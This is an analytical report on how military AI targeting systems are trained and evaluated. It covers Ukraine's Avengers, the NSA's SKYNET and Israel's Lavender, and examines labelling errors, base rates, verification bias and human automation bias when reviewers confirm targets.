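A developer known as Walrus, who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the difficulty was getting enough properly labelled and cleaned footage, rather than enough raw footage. In Walrus's experience, label quality matters far more than model quality.

The ministry names two common uses for the resulting models. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. In the other, a drone enters a designated area, finds a target on its own and acts according to "the mission logic". A labelling error could do more harm in the second case, because there may be no operator to notice that the drone has picked the wrong target, such as a tractor.

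A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, supplies data mainly for shooting down drones. Its datasets include ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. Ukrainian government bodies created the platform with Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and more than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

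### What does the 70 percent figure measure?

Officials often say that Avengers achieves 70 percent, but accounts differ on what it is 70 percent of.

According to the ministry's page on Avengers Labs, the system detects 70 percent of "all enemy targets" during video analysis. The Modern War Institute applies the figure only to vehicles and equipment visible in processed video. Both describe recall, but for different sets of objects. Suppose the processed video shows 100 vehicles and 100 soldiers. The detector finds 140 of the 200 under the ministry's wording. Under the narrower wording, it finds 70 vehicles and an unspecified number of soldiers. If it found only 20 soldiers, its recall for all targets would be 45 percent.

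The oldest wording is Shmyhal's from October 2025, which Euromaidan Press reports as 70 percent accuracy in detecting unique equipment units. "Accuracy" might mean precision, with 70 percent of alerts being correct. "Unique" suggests another reading, in which the system counts each vehicle once, however many frames it appears in, and detects 70 percent of the vehicles at least once. This would again be recall, but a kind that is easier to score well on. If frames were independent, a detector with a 10 percent chance of spotting a tank in any single frame would have a 72 percent chance of spotting it at least once in twelve frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance would be lower.

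The wording about visible equipment is the most plausible of the three because it is the most specific and because Shmyhal was also talking about equipment in October 2025. If it is right, there is no published figure for how well Avengers finds infantry.

The figure also depends on which video Avengers processes. The ministry says the system handles more than 100,000 streams a month, while DELTA carries more than 75,000 a day, or over two million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both cases, Avengers processes roughly one in twenty, and the calculation leaves out any targets in the rest.

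Officials were still quoting 70 percent in 2026, although the ministry had kept adding to the training data. Developers were still working on night detection in October 2025, and the ministry now says the system works day and night. The detector may have improved while the footage got harder, or officials may have repeated an old result, so the published figure is not evidence that retraining has improved Avengers.

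### Who else trains on the data

Ukrainian companies train models on Avengers Labs under licence from the ministry. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* names three start-ups with pilot projects. The first project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases from intruders, which has little to do with targeting. Another explores low-power AI chips for drones. Ninety-two British defence companies later applied for access to Avengers Labs and twelve got it, according to Averre.

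Denmark followed in November. The Ukrainian ministry announced in *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) that Denmark's Defence AI Centre can train, adjust and test models on the platform. The new models are meant for both countries' forces, but the Danish defence ministry did not say what tasks they would perform or when they would be ready, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026).

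Foreign partners train their models inside the platform and cannot download the images, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The delay, whose length is not public, protects soldiers who are still fighting, but partners' models will be slower to learn about new decoys as a result.

Developers also get some footage by other routes. Enabled Intelligence, an American labelling company, offers more than half a million hours of drone video from Ukraine to approved users in that country, the United States and other NATO countries. Its labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and ground activity, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*. The company would not say where it got the footage. It also labels images for the NGA, though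 nobody has reported Maven training on this collection.

### Are strike results used as labels?

Nobody has published evidence that Ukraine uses strike results, misses or points as training labels. DELTA holds several kinds of records that could serve as labels, but developers are known to train on only one.

| Record | Who makes it | What it could teach a model | Public evidence of training on it |
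|---|---|---|---|
| annotated frame | annotators | what the object is | yes |
| classification in DELTA | operator or analyst | what the object is | none, though annotators may use it |
| mission report | drone crew | which missions succeed or fail | none |
| verified result | Brave1 | which strikes hit or destroy | none |
| ePoints | Brave1 | which targets the military values most | none |

The only AI training described in Averre's article uses annotated images for target recognition, though Averre also writes that the stock of strike evidence helps commanders, engineers "and even AI systems" learn what works. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) likewise describes models that recognise and classify objects. Fedorov was talking about commanders' dashboards when he described a system in which "every action is transformed into data, and data into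 decisions".

It would still be surprising if nobody had tried, since a guidance developer would have an obvious use for a million failed missions.

### What is known about Russia

Much less is known about Russian practice. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says Russia has no equivalent of DELTA. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that Russia is trying to build one and that Russia relied heavily on Western servers, which limited how much drone footage it could save. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, described Russia's existing systems as a patchwork that mostly serves higher command. Russian developers can still retrain a detector on a smaller collection, but would find it harder to gather examples from the whole front.

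Russian units also exaggerate their successes. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian sources have posted many AI-altered videos since June 2026 of soldiers raising flags in places Russia had not captured. The institute says some units may do this to convince their superiors that they met a deadline. These videos concern territory, not strikes, but a database built on such reports would contain false successes.

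Russia might have retrained drones on images that Ukraine published. On 30 May, Ukrainian forces released images of a truck that launches long-range attack drones, and within days Russian forces released images of an attack on such a truck. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine showed the world its drone launcher* suggests that the Ukrainian images may have helped AI-guided Russian drones recognise the truck. That is conjecture, since a human analyst could have used the same images to find the truck.

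## How do systems that rank people learn who is a target?

Systems that rank people learn from lists of people whom intelligence officers have judged to belong to an armed group. Training software compares the people listed with the rest of the population, finds what sets them apart, such as how they travel or whom they phone, and scores everyone else by resemblance. The officers' judgments are less reliable labels than the ones a detector learns from, because an annotator can recognize a tank in a clear enough picture but can't tell from a picture or phone record that someone belongs to Hamas.

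### Why membership is hard to label

Someone has to define a label before anyone can apply it to people. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives two examples in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. People roughly agree on which emails are spam, so a spam filter's labels cause little argument. But a company that wants software to pick out good employees must decide whether they are the ones who sell the most or the ones who are never late, and the software will learn whichever definition the company chose.

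A member of an armed group is at least as hard to define as a good employee. In *Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli intelligence source asks whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary is an operative, and whether someone who has left Hamas is still one.

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* points out that belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target. Civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but phone records mostly show whom they know and where they go. A label could therefore be correct about someone's associations and still be wrong about whether attacking them is lawful.

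A list of known members also records past decisions, including bad ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that trained a program on its old admission files in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier decisions had discriminated against them too.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

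Ordinary supervised training needs examples of both members and non-members of a group. An intelligence agency has a short list of known members and usually no list of people it knows to be uninvolved. Everyone else is unlabelled, including the undiscovered members the agency wants to find, though most have nothing to do with the group. Learning from positive and unlabelled examples is a family of methods for this situation.

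The simplest method trains a model to tell listed people from everyone else, then treats a high score as a sign of membership. It relies on the assumption that the known members are a random sample of all members. Suppose the agency knows 20 percent of members, and every member had the same 20 percent chance of ending up on its list, whatever their habits. Then, for people with any given set of habits x:

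P(listed | x) = 0.2 × P(member | x)

In this case, ranking people by how much they resemble those on the list gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of being members. Dividing the resemblance score by 0.2 gives that chance.

Real lists of known members are unlikely to be random samples of a group's membership, because agencies discover the members whose calls they can intercept, whom informants know, or who are senior enough to attract attention.

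| Habit | People | Members | Members on the list | Share of people on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone often | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2% |
| avoid phones | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

Members are three times as common among the people who avoid phones as among the frequent callers. But a model trained on the list will score the frequent callers nearly seven times higher, because the agency has found many more members among them. Collecting more phone records would not fix this, because the model has correctly learned whom the agency tends to notice, not who belongs to the group.

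### SKYNET

The best-documented example is SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from a June 2012 presentation on finding couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. NSA analysts searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They drew 80 features from the phones' metadata, which records where a phone was and which numbers it contacted but not what anyone said. Another presentation published by The Intercept lists some of the behaviour that interested them: taking only incoming calls, swapping SIM cards or handsets often, switching the phone off, and travelling with the same companions.

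The analysts had seven known examples of couriers, each a pairing of a phone number and a SIM card. They held out one pair at a time, trained the model on the other six, and checked whether it could find the held-out pair. For comparison, they drew random Pakistani phones and assumed none belonged to a courier. That assumption does little harm, since couriers must be very rare among 55 million phones.

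The first method averaged the known couriers' behaviour and looked for phones whose behaviour was close to that average. When set to catch half of the couriers, it also flagged 20 percent of the other phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lowered this false-alarm rate to 0.18 percent, and adding more training examples lowered it to 0.008 percent.

The additional examples had much weaker labels. The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number might appear in such a report because its owner was a courier, or because a courier had once called it. Because the analysts selected numbers by travel pattern, the model was also trained to associate those patterns with couriers, whether or not the owners were couriers.

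Such a model can go wrong. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the model gave the highest score to one that probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide identifies as working for Al Jazeera. A journalist who covers militants may well travel and make contacts much as a courier does.

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. The test results support his criticism. A model that finds four of seven couriers could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent. The false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent came from a test on 100,000 phones, so it amounts to eight phones. Every courier in the test was one the NSA had already discovered, so the test could not show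 how well the model would find couriers with different habits.

### How a tiny false-alarm rate produces thousands of wrong names

Even if the NSA's error rates were exactly right, most of the phones its model flagged would have belonged to people who were not couriers. The number of false alarms is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of non-couriers, which was about 55 million. The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers, so the table shows results for two possible numbers, assuming in each case that the model finds half the couriers.

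| False-alarm rate | Wrong phones flagged | Precision with 100 couriers | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | about 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | about 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

Even in the best of these cases, nine out of ten flagged phones belong to someone else. The base rate, the share of the population that the model is meant to find, is so low that wrong flags outnumber correct ones even when errors are very rare.

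The analysts could shorten the list by taking only the highest scores. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, about 33 times as many as expected by chance, so the scores could help analysts decide which phones to monitor next. But being under surveillance doesn't make someone a courier, and there was even less evidence against the other 479 phones.

The slides don't link any score to a strike. Just Security considers it unlikely that the United States chose targets from SKYNET's output alone, and more likely that officers weighed such analysis alongside other sources.

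### What a Unit 8200 officer said about feedback

SKYNET's slides describe an experiment, but the best public description of a people-ranking system that learned from its users in wartime comes from Israel. In February 2023, an officer known as Colonel Yoav, who led the data science and AI centre of the signals intelligence unit 8200, spoke at Tel Aviv University about the May 2021 fighting in Gaza. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people the army had already incriminated.

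According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, the unit starts with a known group, works out each person's close circle, calculates features, ranks the results and sets thresholds. It then uses "intelligence officers’ feedback to improve the algorithm". The commander, Yoav, said the new methods helped produce 200 targets in ten days, whereas earlier work had sometimes taken almost a year.

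He also said that the unit updated its systems 150 times in those ten days. He was talking about keeping the platforms running under wartime strain, so many of the updates may have been ordinary software fixes rather than retraining.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the presentation and identified the method as learning from positive and unlabelled examples. It believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

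Yoav did not say what the officers' feedback consisted of. If they rejected some of the suggested names, those rejections would supply the examples of non-members that this kind of training otherwise lacks. But officers would mostly review people with high scores, so the model would learn little about members it had ranked low. The value of the feedback also depends on how carefully the officers checked the names, and +972 Magazine's sources described reviews of about 20 seconds in the later war.

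There may also have been less correction during that later war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use.

### Who was in Lavender's training data?

+972 Magazine based its account of Lavender on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for the same features in other people.

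A source who had worked with the team that trained the system said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whose jobs include rescuing people from collapsed buildings. The source objected partly because civil defence workers make the same kinds of phone calls as other civilians with public jobs, so a model that learns to treat them as militants will also give higher scores to civilians with similar habits.

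A loose definition causes labelling errors that do more damage than random mistakes. If annotators mislabel a few tractors by accident, the errors tend to partly cancel out. A loose definition mislabels a whole group with similar habits, which gives the model a consistent pattern to learn. This fits the officers' accounts that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers, along with militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

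Human Rights Watch says Gospel, which suggests buildings, probably uses the same kind of learning, though it found less information about how Gospel works. One listed category is the family homes of suspected militants. The label for such a home depends on the label for the person who lives there, so mislabeling the person also mislabels the home.

### What does 90 percent accuracy mean?

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its lists for widespread use. The army denies this account.

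The staff sampled only people whom Lavender had selected, so the 90 percent figure measures precision, not recall. The sample size was reasonable, since 300 names would give a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The definition matters more. The staff were checking for "affiliation with Hamas", and if they defined it as loosely as the training team had, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct answer and missed the error. Suppose they approved 270 of 300 names, and 30 of those 270 worked in civil defence or the police. The reported accuracy would be 90 percent, but only 80 percent of the sample would be fighters.

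The threshold also changed. An officer called B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings, and that at its peak the system marked 37,000 people. A lower threshold adds people whom the model rates as less likely to be targets. If 90 percent of 20,000 names were correct, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names of which 60 percent were correct, the number of wrong names would rise from 2,000 to 8,800 and precision would fall to 76 percent.

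Even so, 90 percent is far better than anything SKYNET could have achieved, and most of the difference could come from the base rate. An Israeli intelligence database that records militants' deaths lists 47,653 Palestinians by name, according to The New Arab's *Israeli figures reveal that 83% of casualties in Gaza civilians* (2025). If that was the number of militants, they were about 2 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million people. A system that marked 37,000 people with 90 percent precision would then have wrongly marked 3,700, or 0.16 percent of the people who were not militants. That false-alarm rate is close to SKYNET's 0.18 percent, which in Pakistan would have produced a list of almost entirely wrong names.

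### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military rejects most of this. In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a fuller account, published that June and updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must examine each target independently, that an authorised officer must approve it, and that neither Lavender nor Gospel can be the sole basis for identifying it.

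The April statement is hard to reconcile with Yoav's talk, in which a senior officer described ranking people by their likeness to known militants. Both could be literally true if Lavender is a database and another tool does the ranking, or if the army stopped using the 2021 system. The fuller account doesn't discuss scores or thresholds, but it says the tools rely on intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". This is consistent with the claim that the training labels came from analysts' earlier judgements.

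The dispute has since moved towards what the systems were for and whether their use was legal. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

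The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reported that Unit 8200 has also been building a language model similar to ChatGPT, using a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. If analysts relied on such a tool to decide who counts as a militant, a ranking model could learn from labels based on the language model's interpretation of phone calls. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

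### What can a death teach the model?

A death in a strike is almost no evidence that the person was a militant. A bomb that hits a house is as likely to kill a teacher as a fighter in the same room. If a man had a 70 percent chance of being a militant based on the evidence before the strike, the chance is still about 70 percent after his death. An army that counts the dead as enemies by default would record him as a militant, as if the chance were 100 percent. Retraining on that record would make the model more confident without giving it any new information.

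Later evidence can change the estimate. An armed group may publish the man's name among its dead fighters, soldiers may find documents, or a commander may mention him in an intercepted call. But armed groups have reasons to honour their members, while nobody routinely announces that a dead man was not a member, and an army may not believe his family if they say so. A training set built from such evidence would therefore gain many confirmed militants and very few confirmed civilians.

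+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that in May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 operatives as dead, 7,330 with certainty and 1,570 as probably dead. A source said that a specific piece of intelligence supported each certain entry. That intelligence seems to have established that a person already listed as an operative had died. It would not necessarily show that the person had been listed correctly, so "certain" would be a poor label for whether someone was an operative.

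Sometimes the person killed is not the one on the list. Officer B. said Lavender's most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, and the army then bombed that person at home. If the army recorded the strike as the militant's death and retrained the model on it, the model would learn that person's calls and movements as those of a confirmed fighter.

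A strike also ends the phone record that might have exposed the mistake. If the son had lived, an analyst might have learned from a few more months of his calls that the phone had changed hands. An arrest would preserve the chance to discover the mistake and let someone question him, although a statement made in custody can also be false.

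## What does a model learn from human confirmation of targets?

A model trained on confirmations learns to predict which of its alerts people will accept. An operator's decision to accept or reject an alert can become a label in the next training set, with accepted alerts labeled as targets and rejected ones as non-targets.

Nobody has reported an armed force training a model on every routine click. Public sources document a narrower practice, in which analysts report errors with Maven's "train AI" button and labellers correct them. The evidence on what training on every click would do comes from arithmetic and from experiments on how people respond to AI advice.

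### What an accepted alert rewards

Let p be the chance that an object in an image is a real target. Reviewers accept real targets with probability a and false alarms with probability b. Then:

P(accepted) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A model trained on clicks learns to estimate this quantity instead of p. If a and b don't vary between images, and a is larger than b, the difference does little harm, because the images most likely to show a target are also the ones reviewers are most likely to accept.

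Reviewers accept some kinds of false alarm more often than others. Suppose they accept 97 percent of real tanks. A blurred vehicle has a 70 percent chance of being a tank, and reviewers accept 20 percent of the false alarms that look like it, so its chance of acceptance is 74 percent. Another object looks like a good inflatable decoy and has a 10 percent chance of being a tank, but reviewers accept 80 percent of the false alarms that look like it, so its chance of acceptance is 82 percent. A model retrained to predict acceptance would rank the likely decoy above the blurred vehicle.

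The alert itself can also raise b if operators accept an object partly because the detector flagged it. The label then partly repeats the model's earlier output. Reviewers who judge independently of the model can still mistake a decoy for a target, but their labels contain information that the model did not supply.

### 1,000 targets and 740 confirmations

In a hypothetical example, a collection of video contains 1,000 real targets. The model flags 700 of them and raises 300 false alarms, and reviewers then check all 1,000 alerts.

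| | Flagged and accepted | Flagged and rejected | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 680 | 20 | 300 |
| Other objects | 60 | 240 | not counted |

Reviewers accept 740 of the 1,000 alerts, so measured precision is 74 percent, although true precision is 70 percent. Sixty of the 740 new positive labels, about 8 percent, are wrong, as are 20 of the 260 rejections.

The error in recall is much larger. Every confirmed target came from one of the model's alerts, so a developer who treats the confirmed list as complete will calculate a recall of 100 percent. The true figure is 70 percent, because 300 targets never reached a reviewer.

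This error is well known in medicine, where it is called verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients who test positive get the definitive test, the first test will seem to miss fewer sick people than it does. The bias also affects medical AI. Surgeons remove only some thyroid nodules, and the laboratory can confirm a diagnosis only for those. According to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, models trained and tested on the removed nodules probably seem to perform better than they would in ordinary patients.

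### If the missed targets become background

In the example, training on whole frames would label the 300 missed targets and the 20 wrongly rejected ones, almost a third of the real targets, as background.

*Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on everyday photographs. The researchers deleted 30 percent of the labels and trained a detector, treating the unlabelled objects as background. Its score, which combines precision and recall across many thresholds, fell from 81.3 to 76.8. When they deleted half the labels, it fell to 69.1.

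They also trained a detector that ignored the unlabelled objects instead of treating them as background. With 30 percent of the labels missing, it scored 79.3. So about 2 points of the original drop in score came from having fewer examples, and about 2.5 came from training the detector to treat real objects as background.

That loss is fairly small, but it could be larger for a targeting model. Wu and colleagues found that the detector still ranked unlabelled objects above empty background but gave them lower confidence scores, so the loss grew as they raised the confidence threshold. A unit that displays only high-confidence alerts could stop seeing targets that its detector still picks up at lower confidence.

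Wu and colleagues also deleted labels at random, which left plenty of labelled examples of each kind of object. But a detector's misses aren't random, and if it misses nearly every tank under camouflage netting, nearly every netted tank in the new training set will count as background, with few correct labels to offset the errors.

### How often do people accept wrong advice?

The reviewers in the example accepted a fifth of the false alarms. The real rate depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

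*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

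In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates, adjusted for skill, age and knowledge of AI, were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

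The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this, partly because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when someone switched answers, and the number of trials suggests that they included people who already agreed with the AI and so had no reason to switch.

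The most important feature of the experiment for confirmation labels is that everyone answered before seeing the advice. An operator reviewing an alert sees the model's answer first, so operators may accept more false alarms than the cadets' results suggest. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook targets the AI fails to flag.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in two simulated drone missions, one with 135 people at a university and one with 423 people online. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one of them was marked. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second.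 Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

The most likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. Both situations occur in war. An operator with a clear view of a howitzer can check the alert, but one looking at a few warm pixels at night has little to check it against.

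Expertise seems to reduce automation bias, though how much is disputed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like their real work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found it much weaker. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists that found a large effect. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the share of correct readings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust.

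AI advice can still improve labels overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If a detector is usually right, operators may therefore make fewer errors with its alerts than they would alone. But many of the remaining errors will be ones the model also made, which retraining most needs to correct.

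### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

According to Katrina Manson's account, reported by GZERO Media (2026), the officer who described approving Maven's detections in this way was an Army artillery targeter. The officer was sceptical of the system at first and later accepted it, but had little insight into why it had flagged each target.

This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show how many of the accepted targets were wrong. Accepting targets quickly would be reasonable if the alerts were nearly always right and easy to check by eye. The cadets' results also suggest that officers may be less credulous than the public.

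A developer can't tell from an unbroken run of acceptances whether the detector is excellent or the reviewer has stopped checking. If reviewers had accepted all 1,000 alerts in the worked example, measured precision would have been 100 percent, but 30 percent of the new positive labels would have been wrong.

The volume of work makes careless checking more likely. GZERO Media reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take more than 400 hours of staff time at five minutes each, or 28 hours at 20 seconds each, the time officers reported for some Lavender reviews.

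A reviewer may accept an alert without believing it. In a small experiment with clinicians, most of them nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect AI recommendations but still accepted half of them (*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*). A dataset that records only whether the reviewer accepted the alert loses such doubts, but a quick confidence rating would preserve some of them.

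### How the alert threshold changes the labels

The alert threshold, the minimum confidence at which reviewers see a detection, also affects which objects get labels. According to C4ISRNET, Floyd said that Maven's algorithm had already picked up things the human eye missed "a couple of times" in the field. This is a reason to use a low threshold at least some of the time.

The next table extends the worked example to three thresholds. The alert counts are invented. Reviewers accept 97 percent of real targets and 20 percent of false alarms at every threshold.

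| Threshold | Real targets flagged | False alarms | Wrong positive labels | Real targets nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 450 | 50 | 2% | 550 |
| Middle | 700 | 300 | 8% | 300 |
| Low | 900 | 2,100 | 32% | 100 |

The high threshold produces the most accurate labels, but they cover mostly targets that the model already recognises with confidence. The low threshold adds many of the difficult targets, which are the most useful for retraining. However, reviewers must then check 3,000 alerts instead of 500, and nearly a third of the positive labels are wrong.

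Acceptance rates would also change in practice. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start rejecting everything, including real targets, and low-confidence objects are often harder to identify. A sensible compromise is to use a high threshold during operations and a lower one on recorded footage, when reviewers have more time.

Developers also need to know which threshold each operator used. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a missing label means that a reviewer saw no target or that the software never displayed the object.

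### Labelling without seeing the model's answer

The most direct way to make reviewers independent is to have a second person label the same images without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, tested how suggestions affect labels by asking people to classify objects in photographs with and without a proposed answer. The proposal raised the share of annotators choosing that answer by an average of 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but did not raise it for one set of street scenes.

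The effect depended on the kind of object, so an armed force would have to measure it separately for each kind of target, but it would not have to label everything twice. Penquitt and colleagues used a small set of blind labels to correct the other labels statistically, which cut the bias for kitchen objects to 7.2 points.

A cheaper option is to have the same reviewer answer before seeing the model's suggestion. An experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports this approach, though classroom decisions are very different from judgments about drone video.

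The second, blind labeller should be someone who has not been using the detector. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. If no such labeller is available, warning the labeller that the detector can be wrong may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings reduced the bias people acquired.

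In the worked example, blind labelling of the flagged objects could catch many of the 60 false targets and the 20 real ones that reviewers rejected. It would find none of the 300 missed targets unless the labeller also searched the rest of the footage.

### Searching footage the model did not flag

To estimate how many targets a model misses, reviewers can search a random sample of the footage in which it raised no alert. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in medicine. Nurses in Uganda used handheld ultrasound to screen about 11,200 children for rheumatic heart disease. Specialists who did not know the results then examined all 522 children who had screened positive and a random sample of 3,301 who had screened negative.

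If the specialists had examined only the children the nurses marked positive, the nurses would have seemed to miss no cases. Among the children the specialists did examine, the nurses had caught 80.3 percent of cases. This figure was too high because the specialists had examined every child marked positive but less than a third of those marked negative. After correcting for this difference, Rwebembera and colleagues estimated that the nurses had caught 60.0 percent of cases.

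This method is less precise when targets are rare. Suppose the unflagged video in the worked example consists of 100,000 short clips, of which 300 contain a missed target. Reviewers who search 3,000 random clips will find about nine. That shows recall is below 100 percent, but the recall estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 84 percent. A simulation study reached a similar conclusion about the standard statistical corrections (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*).

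Some methods find new training examples faster than a random search. Penquitt and colleagues ran a detector over images that people had already labelled and checked every detection that matched no existing label. This uncovered at least 98 percent of the labelling errors, but only 0.4 to 2 percent of the checks found one. Checking only the more confident detections was far more efficient. On COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, 38 percent of these checks found an error, and together they uncovered about half of the errors. But this method can't replace the random sample as a measure of recall, because it never reveals objects that both the labellers and the detector missed.

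Human searchers also miss objects. COCO's original annotators left out about 13 percent of the visible objects. After Penquitt and colleagues had people search each image repeatedly, about 6 percent were still missing.

### Planting known cases

Supervisors can test reviewers by mixing in alerts whose correct answers the supervisors already know. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Bias in the Loop*. They planted errors in figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company emissions reports and asked 2,784 people to check them. Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors that required them to apply a rule from the instructions.

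A test for target reviewers would therefore need difficult cases as well as obvious ones, because obvious cases alone would make the reviewers look much better than they are. A palm tree labelled as a person is an obvious error. A military vehicle that is evacuating wounded soldiers is more difficult, because the reviewer may identify the vehicle correctly and still be wrong to confirm it as a target.

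Beck and colleagues found that offering a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Supervisors could use planted cases to identify the most reliable reviewers and give their labels more weight in training.

The test is safest on recorded footage, because a fake target on a live map could lead to a real strike. But reviewers may be more careful when they're not under pressure, so their scores could overstate how well they check alerts in combat.

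### Letting reviewers answer "unknown"

A reviewer who can only accept or reject must choose a definite label even when unsure. Ukraine's Vezha already allows "unknown", and Penquitt and colleagues gave their annotators a "can't solve" button. They also collected at least 11 answers for each object and recorded how the answers were divided. If seven of 11 people call a shape a tank, a model can train on a 64 percent probability instead of a yes.

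Few armies could spare 11 people for every alert, but they could leave the "unknown" objects out of training. The test by Wu and colleagues suggests this is better than counting them as background, since the detector that ignored unlabelled objects scored 2.5 points higher.

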